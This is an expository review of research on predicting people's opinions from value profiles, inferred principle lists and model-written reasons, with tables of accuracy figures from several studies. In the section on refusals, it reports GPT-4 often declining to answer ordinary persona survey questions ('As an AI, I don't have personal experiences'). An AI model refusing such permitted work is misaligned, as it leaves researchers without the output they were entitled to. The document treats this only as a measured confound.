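Even with an untrained generator, the predictor might have learned to use the profiles in ways a human reader would not recognise. To check, Sorensen and colleagues had it forecast the answer to each question under 100 different profiles and picked the two profiles whose forecasts differed most. They then showed Gemini the question, the two profiles and the two forecasts, and asked it to match each profile to its forecast.

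In one case, the question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The forecast based on a profile with a strong belief in individual liberty gave 92% to "moral", and the forecast based on a profile that put the collective good ahead of individual needs gave 94% to "immoral". The forecasts were therefore easy to match to the correct profiles.

Gemini was right 80% of the time on the chatbot preferences and 90% to 96% of the time on the other five datasets, including 95% on OpinionQA. Guessing would give 50%. The predictor was therefore responding mostly to the profiles' ordinary English meaning.

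The check was fairly easy, since it used the two profiles with the most different forecasts, and the judge was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the best profiles. People might do worse. The check also doesn't show that a profile fits the person it describes. If someone had shuffled the profiles among the raters beforehand, Gemini could have matched each profile to its forecasts just as well.

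### One profile for many people

The part of the study closest to a test on groups asks how well a few shared profiles can replace thousands of individual ones. Sorensen and colleagues draw 100 profiles at random as candidates. The predictor forecasts every question under every candidate, which gives a loss $L(i, v)$ for each rater $i$ and each profile $v$, computed on the rater's seed answers. The researchers then look for the set $C$ of $k$ profiles with the lowest total loss when each rater takes whichever profile in the set fits best:

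$$\min_{|C| = k} \ \sum_i \ \min_{v \in C} L(i, v).$$

Trying every set of profiles would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an arbitrary set and replaces one profile at a time with the best candidate until the set stops changing. Raters who share a profile form a cluster, and each new person joins the cluster whose profile best predicts their seed answers. The researchers then train a new predictor that sees only the cluster's profile and test it on the new people's held-out answers.

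A small invented case shows how this works. Four raters have these total losses under three candidate profiles:

| Rater | Profile A | Profile B | Profile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Ben | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Cara | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Dev | 17 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 56 | 52 | 49 |

If the four must share one profile, C is best, although it is nobody's first choice. With two profiles, the best pair is A for Ann and Ben and B for Cara and Dev, with a total loss of 40. Like C, the best single rationale for a divided group may be a compromise that fits none of its members particularly well.

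The results varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the share of the raw answers' usable information that each set of profiles preserved.

| Dataset | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

On OpinionQA, two profiles, one per cluster, preserved more than half of the information (51% in the paper's main text, 56% in its detailed results), and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. So on this survey, most of an individual profile's value to the predictor came from identifying which of two camps the person belonged to. One cluster was mostly self-described liberals and the other almost entirely self-described conservatives, although neither the generator nor the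 clustering algorithm had access to anyone's stated ideology.

The DICES clusters cut across every demographic category almost evenly. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other described a strong reaction to negativity and a sensitivity to possible harm. Grouping people by age, sex or country would have missed this division, because the best demographic grouping, by country, provided only 0.002 nats of information, compared with 0.064 for the two clusters. On OpinionQA, four clusters provided 0.109 nats, compared with 0.091 from grouping people by ideology.

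Surprisingly, eight shared profiles do better on DICES than profiles written for each rater. The selection procedure probably explains part of this. The generator writes each individual profile once, without feedback on whether it helps prediction, whereas the clustering algorithm tries 100 profiles on each rater's seed answers and keeps those that work best with this predictor. The improvement may come as much from this selection as from any real similarity among the raters.

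Clustering worked poorly on the other two large datasets. Two clusters did not help on either, and eight preserved less than half of the information. Sorensen and colleagues say that the algorithm may have missed the best clusters or that the raters may not fall into a few types. The second explanation is very plausible for ValuePrism, which contains thousands of distinct values, more than a random draw of 100 candidates could have covered. A group's opinions may be equally hard to condense, in which case no single rationale will predict them well.

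The clusters also differ from the groups in an opinion poll. The algorithm puts people together because the same profile predicts their answers, so a shared profile is bound to fit them fairly well, whereas retired farmers or Catholics belong to their group whatever they think. Each shared profile also began as a description of one person, and nobody asked the generator to explain what a group had in common. The results show that one profile can predict the answers of many people who think alike, but not that a model can write such a profile for a group defined in advance.

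Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether value profiles could predict disagreement within a population. For each item in three of the datasets, they drew 100 profiles and calculated how often two simulated raters would give the same answer. The estimates rose with the real rate of agreement in all three datasets, but the relationship was clearly significant in only two, and the estimates explained less than 20% of the variation. This is partly because only about five people had rated each item, which made the real rates uncertain.

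### New people, familiar questions

The experiment tested the predictor on new people, but often on questions that were in its training data. Everyone in the OpinionQA data answered the same 77 questions, so the predictor had been trained on thousands of other people's answers to each test question. It could learn directly that people with "conservative" in their profile tend to choose a certain option on a certain question, without working out what conservative values imply. The same was true of DICES. The hate-speech and moral-judgement datasets were harder in this respect because they contain 19,000 and 31,000 different items, each judged by only a few raters.

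Some of the predictor's skill carried over to new datasets. For each of the six datasets, Sorensen and colleagues averaged the weights of the predictors they had trained on the other five and tested the resulting model on the sixth. Its loss was always equal to or lower than that of the original Gemma model, though training on the dataset itself worked best. But the profile and the held-out answers always came from the same survey or task, so the experiment does not show whether a profile inferred from someone's political answers would predict their views on another subject. Researchers have since tested that kind of transfer using respondents' own reasons.

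No rater confirmed that a profile was right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the generator may just pick one. A wrong profile lowers the score only if it changes the predictions. Methods that compress preference judgements into a list of principles face the same ambiguity. The researchers suggest letting people correct their own profiles, which would also show how often the generator had been wrong.

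The researchers made one attempt to predict people's reasons. The Habermas-Likert participants had written a few sentences justifying each rating, and the researchers trained a predictor to forecast these justifications. Earlier examples of a person's ratings and justifications improved the predictions, but the profiles did not improve them significantly. The examples may have helped only by revealing habits of style, since some participants began every justification with the same phrase. The predictor may also have had too little training, with 3,100 ratings. The result is therefore weak evidence that the profiles miss people's reasons, but it doesn't support the idea that they capture them.

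## Lists of principles inferred from preference data

A value profile describes a person, and the predictor has to infer what such a person would choose. Some researchers instead infer rules for making the choice. They start from *preference data*, records of which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Developers use these records, which don't include people's reasons, to train and rank language models. This research has measured how much a text's score depends on the model that reads it, though choosing between chatbot responses is different from holding a political opinion.

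### Inferring the list

In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, called a *constitution*, and a model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and work back to a list. They look for the list $c$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n.$$

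Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices a model $M$ makes after reading the list. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which these choices match, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed. Because $M$ is part of the formula, the best list for one model may not be the best for another.

Their algorithm approximates the solution in five steps.

1. **Generation.** A model reads one comparison at a time, with the preferred response marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
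2. **Clustering.** Software groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. **Subsampling.** The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. **Testing.** A model applies each remaining principle separately to every comparison and records which response it favours, or that it does not apply.
5. **Filtering.** The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or do not help. It ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

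A model then reads the finished list and chooses between pairs of responses. With new pairs, this is close to a rationale-only test.

Findeis and colleagues ran such a test on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people each judged. They used 65 comparisons to infer a list and another 65 to test it. GPT-4o matched 68.5% of people's choices with the list and 72.6% without it. GPT-4o already shared most of these preferences, so a list could add little. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the response people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched 26.9% of the reversed choices without a list and 66.4% with one inferred from the reversed data. The improvement must have come from the list, because GPT-4o's own preferences conflicted with most of the reversed choices.

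However, GPT-4o may not have applied the principles one by one. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles, such as choosing the response with "incorrect or nonsensical logic", can lead a model to pick the worse response even where no principle applies. Similarly, a rationale that reveals a group's party could help a predictor on questions the rationale doesn't address.

Testing and filtering were essential. When the researchers picked principles at random from the clusters instead, the 66.4% fell to 40.8%.

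### Lists for particular groups and people

The researchers also inferred lists for two groups in PRISM, the set of chatbot preferences from the value-profile experiment. An earlier analysis found that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, while people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 comparisons in which the first group (A) preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second (B) rejected Llama-2-7b. They also inferred lists for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The table shows how often GPT-4o matched the real choices, averaged over six runs.

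| Whose choices | With their own list | With no list | With the other group's or user's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 choices) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 choices) | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| User A (12 choices) | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B (9 choices) | 94.4% | 88.9% | 79.6% |

Each list worked best on the choices it was inferred from. Group A's lists repeatedly included principles in favor of concise responses, and Group B's often included principles in favor of more detail.

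This is weak evidence about the groups' reasons, though. The researchers had too few comparisons to hold any back, so they scored each list on the same choices the model had used to write it. User A's improvement is about one extra correct choice. One of that user's lists includes the principle of choosing the response that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", which is unlikely to help with many other questions.

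Another problem is that Group A's data contains only comparisons that Mistral-7b won. Any accurate description of how Mistral-7b writes would therefore score well, whether or not the group chose its responses for their conciseness. A stronger test would include comparisons in which Group A rejected Mistral-7b, and would check whether the list predicts the group's choices better than it predicts other people's.

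### Five ways to apply one list

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is not a complete decision rule because it does not specify how to combine the principles. They separate three roles. The *discoverer*, which corresponds to the generator of a rationale, proposes principles. The *annotator* applies each principle to each comparison and records a vote for one response or "not applicable". The *executor*, which corresponds to the predictor, uses the list to make the final choice.

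The researchers used AlpacaEval (128 test comparisons), Chatbot Arena (400) and PRISM (400). They tried six models on each dataset (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1), for a total of 18 set-ups. Each list had 30 principles, chosen so that a majority vote among them would reproduce as many of the training choices as possible.

They then gave the same list to five executors. A model judge read the whole list and picked a response. The other four used only the annotator's votes. A majority vote counted them, and a priority vote followed whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training data. A decision tree and LightGBM, a set of many small trees, learned from the training data how to combine the votes. The table gives average results on the test comparisons for both the original principles and a refined version.

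| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with model judge, original | Agreement with model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote made the same choice on 73.4% of comparisons, well above the roughly 53% expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracies and agreement rate imply that both were right on only about 49% of comparisons and both wrong on about 24%. On the remaining 27%, only one was right, so whether the list predicted the choice depended on which executor applied it.

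The model judge's advantage over the majority vote probably came partly from its own preferences. When DeepSeek filled all the roles on AlpacaEval, at least half of its 30 original principles applied to none of the test comparisons, yet the judge scored 68.0% and the majority vote 61.7%. Clifford and colleagues did not test the judges without a list, so their results don't show how much of the 64.5% average came from the principles. In Findeis and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o scored better without a list, which suggests that the principles may have contributed little.

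Models also differed in how they applied a single principle. When two models both labelled an original principle as applicable, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model applied the same principle twice. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 73.0%, but the detailed results show that 73.0% is the figure for the refined principles.) Much of the gap came from the smaller models. DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the other models only 65% to 67% of the time.

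### What refining the principles changed

To refine the principles, Clifford and colleagues test each candidate on a small sample of the training comparisons and discard those that rarely apply or are often wrong. They show the discoverer cases where a middling principle worked and cases where it failed, and ask for a better version. One original AlpacaEval list includes a preference for "more specific hashtags". The refined version of that list includes a preference for "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

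The model judge gained only one point from the refined principles, which is within the margin of error. The majority vote gained 3.9 points and nearly matched the judge. Since a majority vote cannot use criteria outside the principles, its gain is better evidence that the principles had improved.

Different models still interpreted the refined principles differently. Their agreement on votes hardly changed, at 73.0%, and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues attribute the fall largely to GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, which had to apply more complex wording. An "unless" clause settles one conflict in advance, but the reader still has to judge when detail is excessive.

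### When two principles conflict

An example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows why the executor matters. Suppose a list contains only the principles "be helpful" and "refer to experts", and a user with a headache asks for advice. The first principle favours the response "Take an aspirin", the second favours "See a doctor", and the list has no rule for choosing between them.

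- A majority vote is tied at one each. Clifford and colleagues' rule settles ties in favour of response A, so it picks the aspirin.
- A priority vote depends on past accuracy. If "refer to experts" was right in 70% of the training comparisons where it applied and "be helpful" in 60%, it picks the doctor.
- A model judge has to decide for itself which principle matters more. One judge might put 80% on the doctor and another 30%.

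If the group preferred the doctor, the two judges have log losses of 0.223 and 1.204 nats after reading exactly the same words.

Buyl and colleagues looked for conflicts between principles in two datasets of human judgements about chatbot safety, using 21 principles from a separate project. GPT-4o decided which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons, and the researchers used these cases to rank the principles by how often each annotator sided with them. On one dataset, GPT-4o ranked 35% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%. When a list of principles leaves out their priorities, a model judge may therefore fill in ones that the people it is predicting do not share.

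Even when no principles conflicted, the human annotators on that dataset rejected the response the principles favoured 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues chose the principles after people had made their judgements, so some annotators may have had reasons the list left out, or GPT-4o may have misjudged what the principles implied. That is a likelier explanation than the one in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a commentary on this research that treats such cases as misreading or ignoring the principles.

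A rationale for a group can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose the rationale is that the group distrusts large companies and wants parents to control what children see online, and the held-out question is whether social media companies should have to check users' ages. Distrust of companies counts against the requirement, since people would have to give these companies their documents, while the wish for parental control counts in favour. A predictor that puts 70% on "yes" has weighed the two reasons itself, perhaps using what it already knows about similar groups. The score then depends on both the rationale and the predictor, and another predictor could get a very different score from the same rationale. The generator could leave less to the predictor by stating which concern usually outweighs the other.

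### Using several predictors or a fixed rule

One possible remedy is to score the same rationale with several predictors and report the range, which can be wide. In the experiment with reversed choices, the lists raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.9% to 66.4%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 35.9% to 39.5%. When Findeis and colleagues gave one of the best lists to two Claude 3 models, the models scored 59% and 60%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, which had written the list.

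Researchers could also tell every predictor how to read the text. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This is a strict measure, because five models would reach that level if each independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time. On the five most disputed rules, instructions based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, generally reduced the disagreement, though predictors that agree more are not necessarily more accurate.

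Predictors can also agree when the text doesn't settle the answer. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broadly similar priorities, so models like these could make the same forecast from a vague rationale because they share the same assumptions. A narrow range of scores is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a wide range is a clear warning that the text leaves the answer open.

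A fixed rule such as a majority vote stops the predictor from choosing how to weigh the reasons, and with the refined principles it lowered accuracy by only about one point. A model still has to determine what each reason implies for each question, and different models gave different answers to this more than a quarter of the time. The choice of rule also affects the predictions. With the original principles, majority and priority votes made different choices on about 17% of comparisons, although they used the same annotations.

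Learning the rule from data did not solve this. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. For 29 principles that is more than 16,000, so a tree small enough to read can use only a few of them.

A more informative test keeps the predictor the same and changes the text. The predictor forecasts a group's answers with no rationale, with the group's own rationale, and with another group's rationale. Findeis and colleagues' comparison of Groups A and B has this form, though it lacks held-out choices. Repeating the comparison with several predictors would show whether the benefit of the group's own rationale carries over from one predictor to another, but it would not bound how an untested predictor might behave.

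### Different lists with the same score

Very different lists can also predict about equally well. On PRISM, the original lists from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini scored 65.7% and 66.0% with a model judge. DeepSeek's principles included showing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were close. However, each model judged with its own list, so the scores may be close partly because the judges are similar. Under a majority vote the lists scored 65.2% and 60.8%, but that difference could be due to chance with 400 test comparisons.

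A cleaner comparison uses the same model and pool of candidate principles and changes only how the algorithm selects 30 of them. One method chooses principles that correct one another's mistakes, while the other chooses those that perform best individually, many of which are near-duplicates. With the original principles, the model judge averaged 64.5% with the first kind of list and 64.1% with the second.

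A principle can also predict choices without being anyone's reason for them. The best list for the original AlpacaEval choices begins with a preference for responses that include "redundant information". Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed it. The principle may not have predicted choices reliably either. When GPT-4o-mini applied an almost identical principle to all 648 comparisons, it judged the principle relevant to only 7% of them, and the principle matched the annotators' preference in 45% of those. The original principle may have made the list because of the small sample, the model that applied it, or both.

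People can abuse this ambiguity when explaining a demographic group's preferences. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could choose, from several explanations that fit the data, the one that supports a prejudice. Held-out questions can rule out some of these explanations, but they can't separate two that lead to the same prediction on every available question. That requires other evidence, such as members' own words.

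## Model-written reasons for a survey respondent's answers

In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a separate reason for each of a person's seed answers, whereas a value profile condenses all of those answers into one text. The survey respondents never gave reasons, so the model invents them. The researchers add these reasons to the predictor's prompt, next to the answers, and measure whether this improves forecasts of the person's other answers. They call the method PB&J, short for "Psychology of Behavior and Judgments".

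### How the method works

The researchers take eight of a respondent's answers and turn each one into a statement, such as "I'm not very focused on my professional life right now". The generator reads the person's demographic details and all eight statements, and the prompt asks it for a reasonable explanation that the person would give for one of them. It does this separately for each statement. The predictor then reads everything and answers a held-out question as that person:

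$$r_j = \text{LM}_{\text{gen}}(j, \mathcal D, \mathcal J, \psi), \qquad \hat y = \text{LM}_{\text{pred}}\big(x,\ \mathcal D,\ \{(j, r_j) : j \in \mathcal J\}\big).$$

$\mathcal D$ stands for the demographic details, $\mathcal J$ for the seed answers, $j$ for one of those answers and $r_j$ for the reason written for it. The held-out question is $x$, and $\psi$ is an optional instruction about what kind of reason to write. The same model writes the reasons and predicts the answer to $x$, without being trained for either task. The researchers tried GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a small open model.

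They call the instruction $\psi$ a *psychological scaffold* and compare four of them with free-form reasons.

- **Life experiences.** The generator makes up a specific experience or detail that would explain the answer.
- **Big Five.** The reason refers to personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
- **Schwartz values.** The reason refers to ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed, such as security, tradition and self-direction.
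- **Primal world beliefs.** The reason refers to how far the person sees the world as safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (full of purpose).

One respondent was a married woman under 30 from the South, a liberal Democrat with a postgraduate education. She was somewhat concerned that climate change would harm her personally. Using the life-experiences scaffold, GPT-4 wrote that she was studying environmental sciences, loved hiking and camping, and found it heartbreaking to see wildfires destroy forests. None of these details came from the survey. Using primal world beliefs, it wrote that she believed only weakly that the world is safe, because climate change threatens stability, and only weakly that it is alive, because the climate does not act with a purpose. It also wrote that she believed strongly that the world is enticing, which encouraged her to learn about the issue.

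The first explanation is probably false in its details. The second is harder to check, and an interest in learning about climate change hardly explains a fear of being harmed by it. GPT-4 also writes each reason separately, so when explaining the same woman's next answer, it could describe her as strongly believing that the world is safe.

### Results for opinions and films

For OpinionQA, Joshi and colleagues used 750 respondents, 50 for each of 15 survey topics, and forecast ten held-out answers from each respondent. They also tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each of 100 people, they used eight earlier ratings as seed answers and forecast ten later ones. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct forecasts.

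| Predictor reads | OpinionQA, GPT-4 | OpinionQA, Mistral | MovieLens, GPT-4 | MovieLens, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 20.6 | 32.1 | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| Demographics | 45.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 22.9 |
| Seed answers | 33.6 | 38.4 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| Demographics and seed answers | 49.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 21.2 |
| The same, with chain of thought | 49.2 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| The same, with free-form reasons | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
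| … with life experiences | 54.1 | 47.6 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| … with Big Five reasons | 53.6 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| … with Schwartz values | 53.5 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 |
| … with primal world beliefs | 54.4 | 45.5 | 38.0 | 30.5 |

On OpinionQA, the best scaffold raised GPT-4's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or about 360 more correct forecasts out of 7,500. The improvement appeared across education, race, income and gender groups. Explaining the respondent's old answers before forecasting the new one was more useful than ordinary chain of thought about the new question, which did not help.

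The choice of scaffold made little difference to opinion forecasts. Free-form reasons provided most of GPT-4's gain, and all five versions scored within a point of one another. The researchers' significance tests imply a standard error of about half a point for the gains, so the ranking of the versions could easily change. The ranking was different with Mistral, where primal world beliefs came fourth and only life experiences did better than free-form reasons.

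On MovieLens, free-form reasons lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 34.8% to 24.8% and increased the average distance between predicted and real ratings from 0.81 to 1.33 points. Schwartz values raised accuracy to 39.9%. This may be because a free-form reason for disliking a film tends to be about that film, while a value such as tradition also applies to other films.

### Reasons that people wrote themselves

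In a pilot, Joshi and colleagues also recruited 100 people to answer 30 OpinionQA questions about food, economics and America in 2050. The participants wrote reasons for their first nine answers, and GPT-4 predicted the other 21.

Given demographics and seed answers, GPT-4 was right 39.4% of the time. Free-form generated reasons raised this to 44.6%, primal world beliefs to 46.7% and the participants' own reasons to 48.5%. The 1.8-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the pilot had too few participants to establish that generated reasons are as good as real ones. *PrimeX* also provides data for this comparison.

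The participants' reasons contained information that was not available to GPT-4. One participant thought modern medical treatments were worth their cost because the radio host Garrison Keillor had a heart valve replaced and then entertained listeners for another 20 years. GPT-4 attributed the same answer to a belief in a safe and cooperative world.

Joshi and colleagues describe some other pairs as similar reasoning, but this can overstate the similarity. One participant thought that legal immigrants did not contribute too much to economic inequality, and explained that capitalism produces inequality "with or without them". GPT-4's version is mostly praise for what immigrants bring to the country, and "systemic policies and structures" appears only at the end. A reader would expect hostility to capitalism in the participant's other answers after reading the participant's own sentence, but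 might not after reading GPT-4's paragraph.

### Refusals, wording and length

Without any information about the person, GPT-4 scored only 20.6% on OpinionQA and 8.6% in the pilot, partly because it often refused to answer, with replies such as "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, found that the share of OpinionQA questions GPT-4 would answer fell from 97.6% in the March 2023 version to 22.1% in the June version, which Joshi and colleagues used.

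Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 for its own opinion, so it may refuse less often when prompted to answer as a survey respondent. Refusals could still explain why GPT-4 did worse than Mistral when both were given only the seed answers. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 11.6 points when reasons based on primal world beliefs were added to those answers, without demographics. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4 answering more often rather than more accurately.

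Joshi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's baseline worked best when the prompt asked what the person would answer (third person), while PB&J worked best when it asked what "you" would answer (first person), so their main results use a different wording for each. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy on OpinionQA with both wordings.

| Predictor reads | Third-person question | First-person question |
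|---|---|---|
| Demographics and seed answers | 49.6% | 32.1% |
| The same, with reasons in the first person | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| The same, with reasons in the third person | 51.1% | 53.1% |

Comparing each method at its best is a fair way to find the most accurate predictor, but keeping the question the same is a better way to measure how much the reasons contribute. The reasons add only 0.8 to 1.5 points with the third-person question. They add more than 20 points with the first-person question, perhaps because they help GPT-4 stay in the role instead of refusing.

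Refusals probably had little effect on the third-person baseline, because GPT-4 was no more accurate when the chain-of-thought prompt told it not to abstain. GPT-4's 4.8-point gain may therefore have more to do with how well it plays a role than with what it learns about the person. Mistral gained about as much and shows less sign of refusing, which suggests that the reasons help with prediction. But its baseline and PB&J prompts also differed in wording, and the published comparison of wordings covers only GPT-4.

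The reasons also make the prompt much longer, since each can run to nearly 200 words, but length alone does not seem to explain the gain. PB&J beat the baselines with every number of seed answers the researchers tried, and its lead was larger with two answers, when the prompt was shorter. In the pilot, GPT-4 was less accurate when given the reasons from all the scaffolds together (41.4%) than when given those from primal world beliefs alone (46.7%). On MovieLens, free-form reasons lengthened the prompt and lowered accuracy.

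### With the answers still in the prompt

PB&J gives the predictor the demographics and seed answers along with the rationale, so it measures what the rationale adds to them rather than how well the rationale predicts alone. Sorensen and colleagues measured how well a profile could replace the answers. A rationale could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a perfect summary of the eight answers would score highly as a replacement but might add nothing when the prompt also includes the answers.

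To turn PB&J into a rationale-only test, a researcher would have to delete the demographics and answers from its prompt, and also either remove them from the reasons or tell the generator to leave them out. Depending on the scaffold, between 89% and 99% of GPT-4's reasons mention at least one demographic detail, and the published examples tend to restate the answer they explain. A predictor could therefore recover much of the deleted information from the reasons.

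### How a false reason can help

Joshi and colleagues say that the generated reasons may not be the person's own, and that they had no way to check this for the OpinionQA respondents. In the pilot, one participant thought that medical treatments often create as many problems as they solve and gave the reason "Over priced medical care", but GPT-4 wrote about side effects and the complexity of the human body.

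Even so, GPT-4's reason could help with some questions. Someone who complains about prices and someone who worries about side effects might both say that the health system works badly. They are more likely to differ on whether the government should cap drug prices or whether new drugs need longer testing. If most held-out questions are general, like the one about the health system, a false reason can score nearly as well as the true one. This is more likely in the OpinionQA experiment, because each person's seed and held-out answers came from the same survey topic.

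A generated reason can also help by making explicit what the answers already suggest. GPT-4 has only the respondent's demographics and eight answers, so its reasons cannot contain new facts about the person. But the predictor may not draw every useful conclusion from those answers. One respondent said that her family put no pressure on her to marry her partner, and GPT-4's reason was that she believed in independence and making her own decisions. If that guess is right, the predictor can apply it to questions unrelated to marriage. Similarly, the young woman's hiking trips may be fictional, but they could still help the predictor infer her actual environmental views.

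Invented details can also make predictions less accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, had six open models write descriptions of imaginary Americans, starting from census data on age, sex, race and state. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the real results when it used the census data alone. The more detail it had invented, the more the simulated votes shifted towards the Democrats, who won every state when it used free-form descriptions. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar shift.

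Those descriptions did not have to fit anyone's real answers, which may be why invention did more harm there than in PB&J. But PB&J could have the same problem without it showing in the accuracy scores. Suppose 50 of a group's 100 members agree with a statement. A predictor that is right about 25 people on each side is 50% accurate and correctly forecasts that half the group agrees. Another predictor that is right about all 50 who agree but only 4 of those who disagree is 54% accurate, yet it forecasts that 96% of the group agrees. Anyone using invented reasons for groups, as in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), should therefore check the forecast shares as well as individual accuracy.

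Testing possible reasons may help to select better ones. Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, give the example of someone who orders orange juice in a café. Thirst could explain the order, but it would explain ordering water just as well. Liking orange juice is a better explanation because it predicts the particular choice. Their method has a model write four possible reasons for something a person said. A predictor then tries to reconstruct the remark from each reason and the preceding conversation, and the method keeps the reason that gives the best reconstruction.

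Zhu and colleagues used the selected reasons to help a model predict new remarks by eight people, including US Supreme Court justices and British prime ministers. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predictions based on selected reasons were closer to the real remark than those based on unselected reasons in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. With a judge model from another family, the figure was 52.1%. The improvement is small, and the researchers caution that a reason that passes their test may not be the person's real one.

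They also tested whether true reasons work better than invented ones. Since nobody can observe a person's actual reasoning, they replaced the person with GPT-5-mini and treated the reasoning it wrote before each remark as the true reasoning. Qwen3-8B then predicted GPT-5-mini's new remarks from past examples, which included either this reasoning or reasons Qwen3-8B had invented. The true reasoning gave the better prediction in 56.4% of the 307 comparisons with a winner. However, GPT-5-mini is the stronger model, so its reasoning may have helped because it was better written rather than because it was true. Having GPT-5-mini invent reasons for the same remarks would help separate the two explanations.

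## Whether respondents' own reasons predict better than generated ones

People explaining their own answers can draw on anything in their lives, while a model inventing reasons for them has only the facts in its prompt, so people's own reasons ought to predict their other answers better. Joshi and colleagues' pilot was too small to settle this. *PrimeX*, a dataset from 2025, allows a larger comparison, and also a harder one in which the predictor uses someone's reasons on one subject to forecast their answers on others.

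### The respondents and the two kinds of explanation

The researchers recruited 858 US residents, who each answered 30 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of three Pew surveys. The surveys covered food and medicine, economic inequality, and what America will be like in 2050. The researchers chose opinion questions that divide the public. Respondents also explained their answers to the first three questions from each survey, for up to nine explanations per person. At the end, they filled in an 18-item questionnaire on primal world beliefs, the worldview scale that Joshi and colleagues used as a scaffold.

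Respondents were invited to mention experiences, feelings or values, and asked not to simply repeat the opinion. The quality of their answers varied. One person who thought organic produce was healthier wrote that fruit and vegetables are better than supplements and medicines, which has nothing to do with organic farming. Another, who saw no difference, wrote a careful paragraph about missing standards and inflated prices.

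The researchers split the respondents into 430 for training and 428 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 180 explanations from the training group, the 20 most helpful for each of the nine questions. Each example gave the model a person's demographic details and one answer, and the target was the explanation that person had written. The fine-tuned model then generated explanations for the test respondents' answers, one answer at a time.

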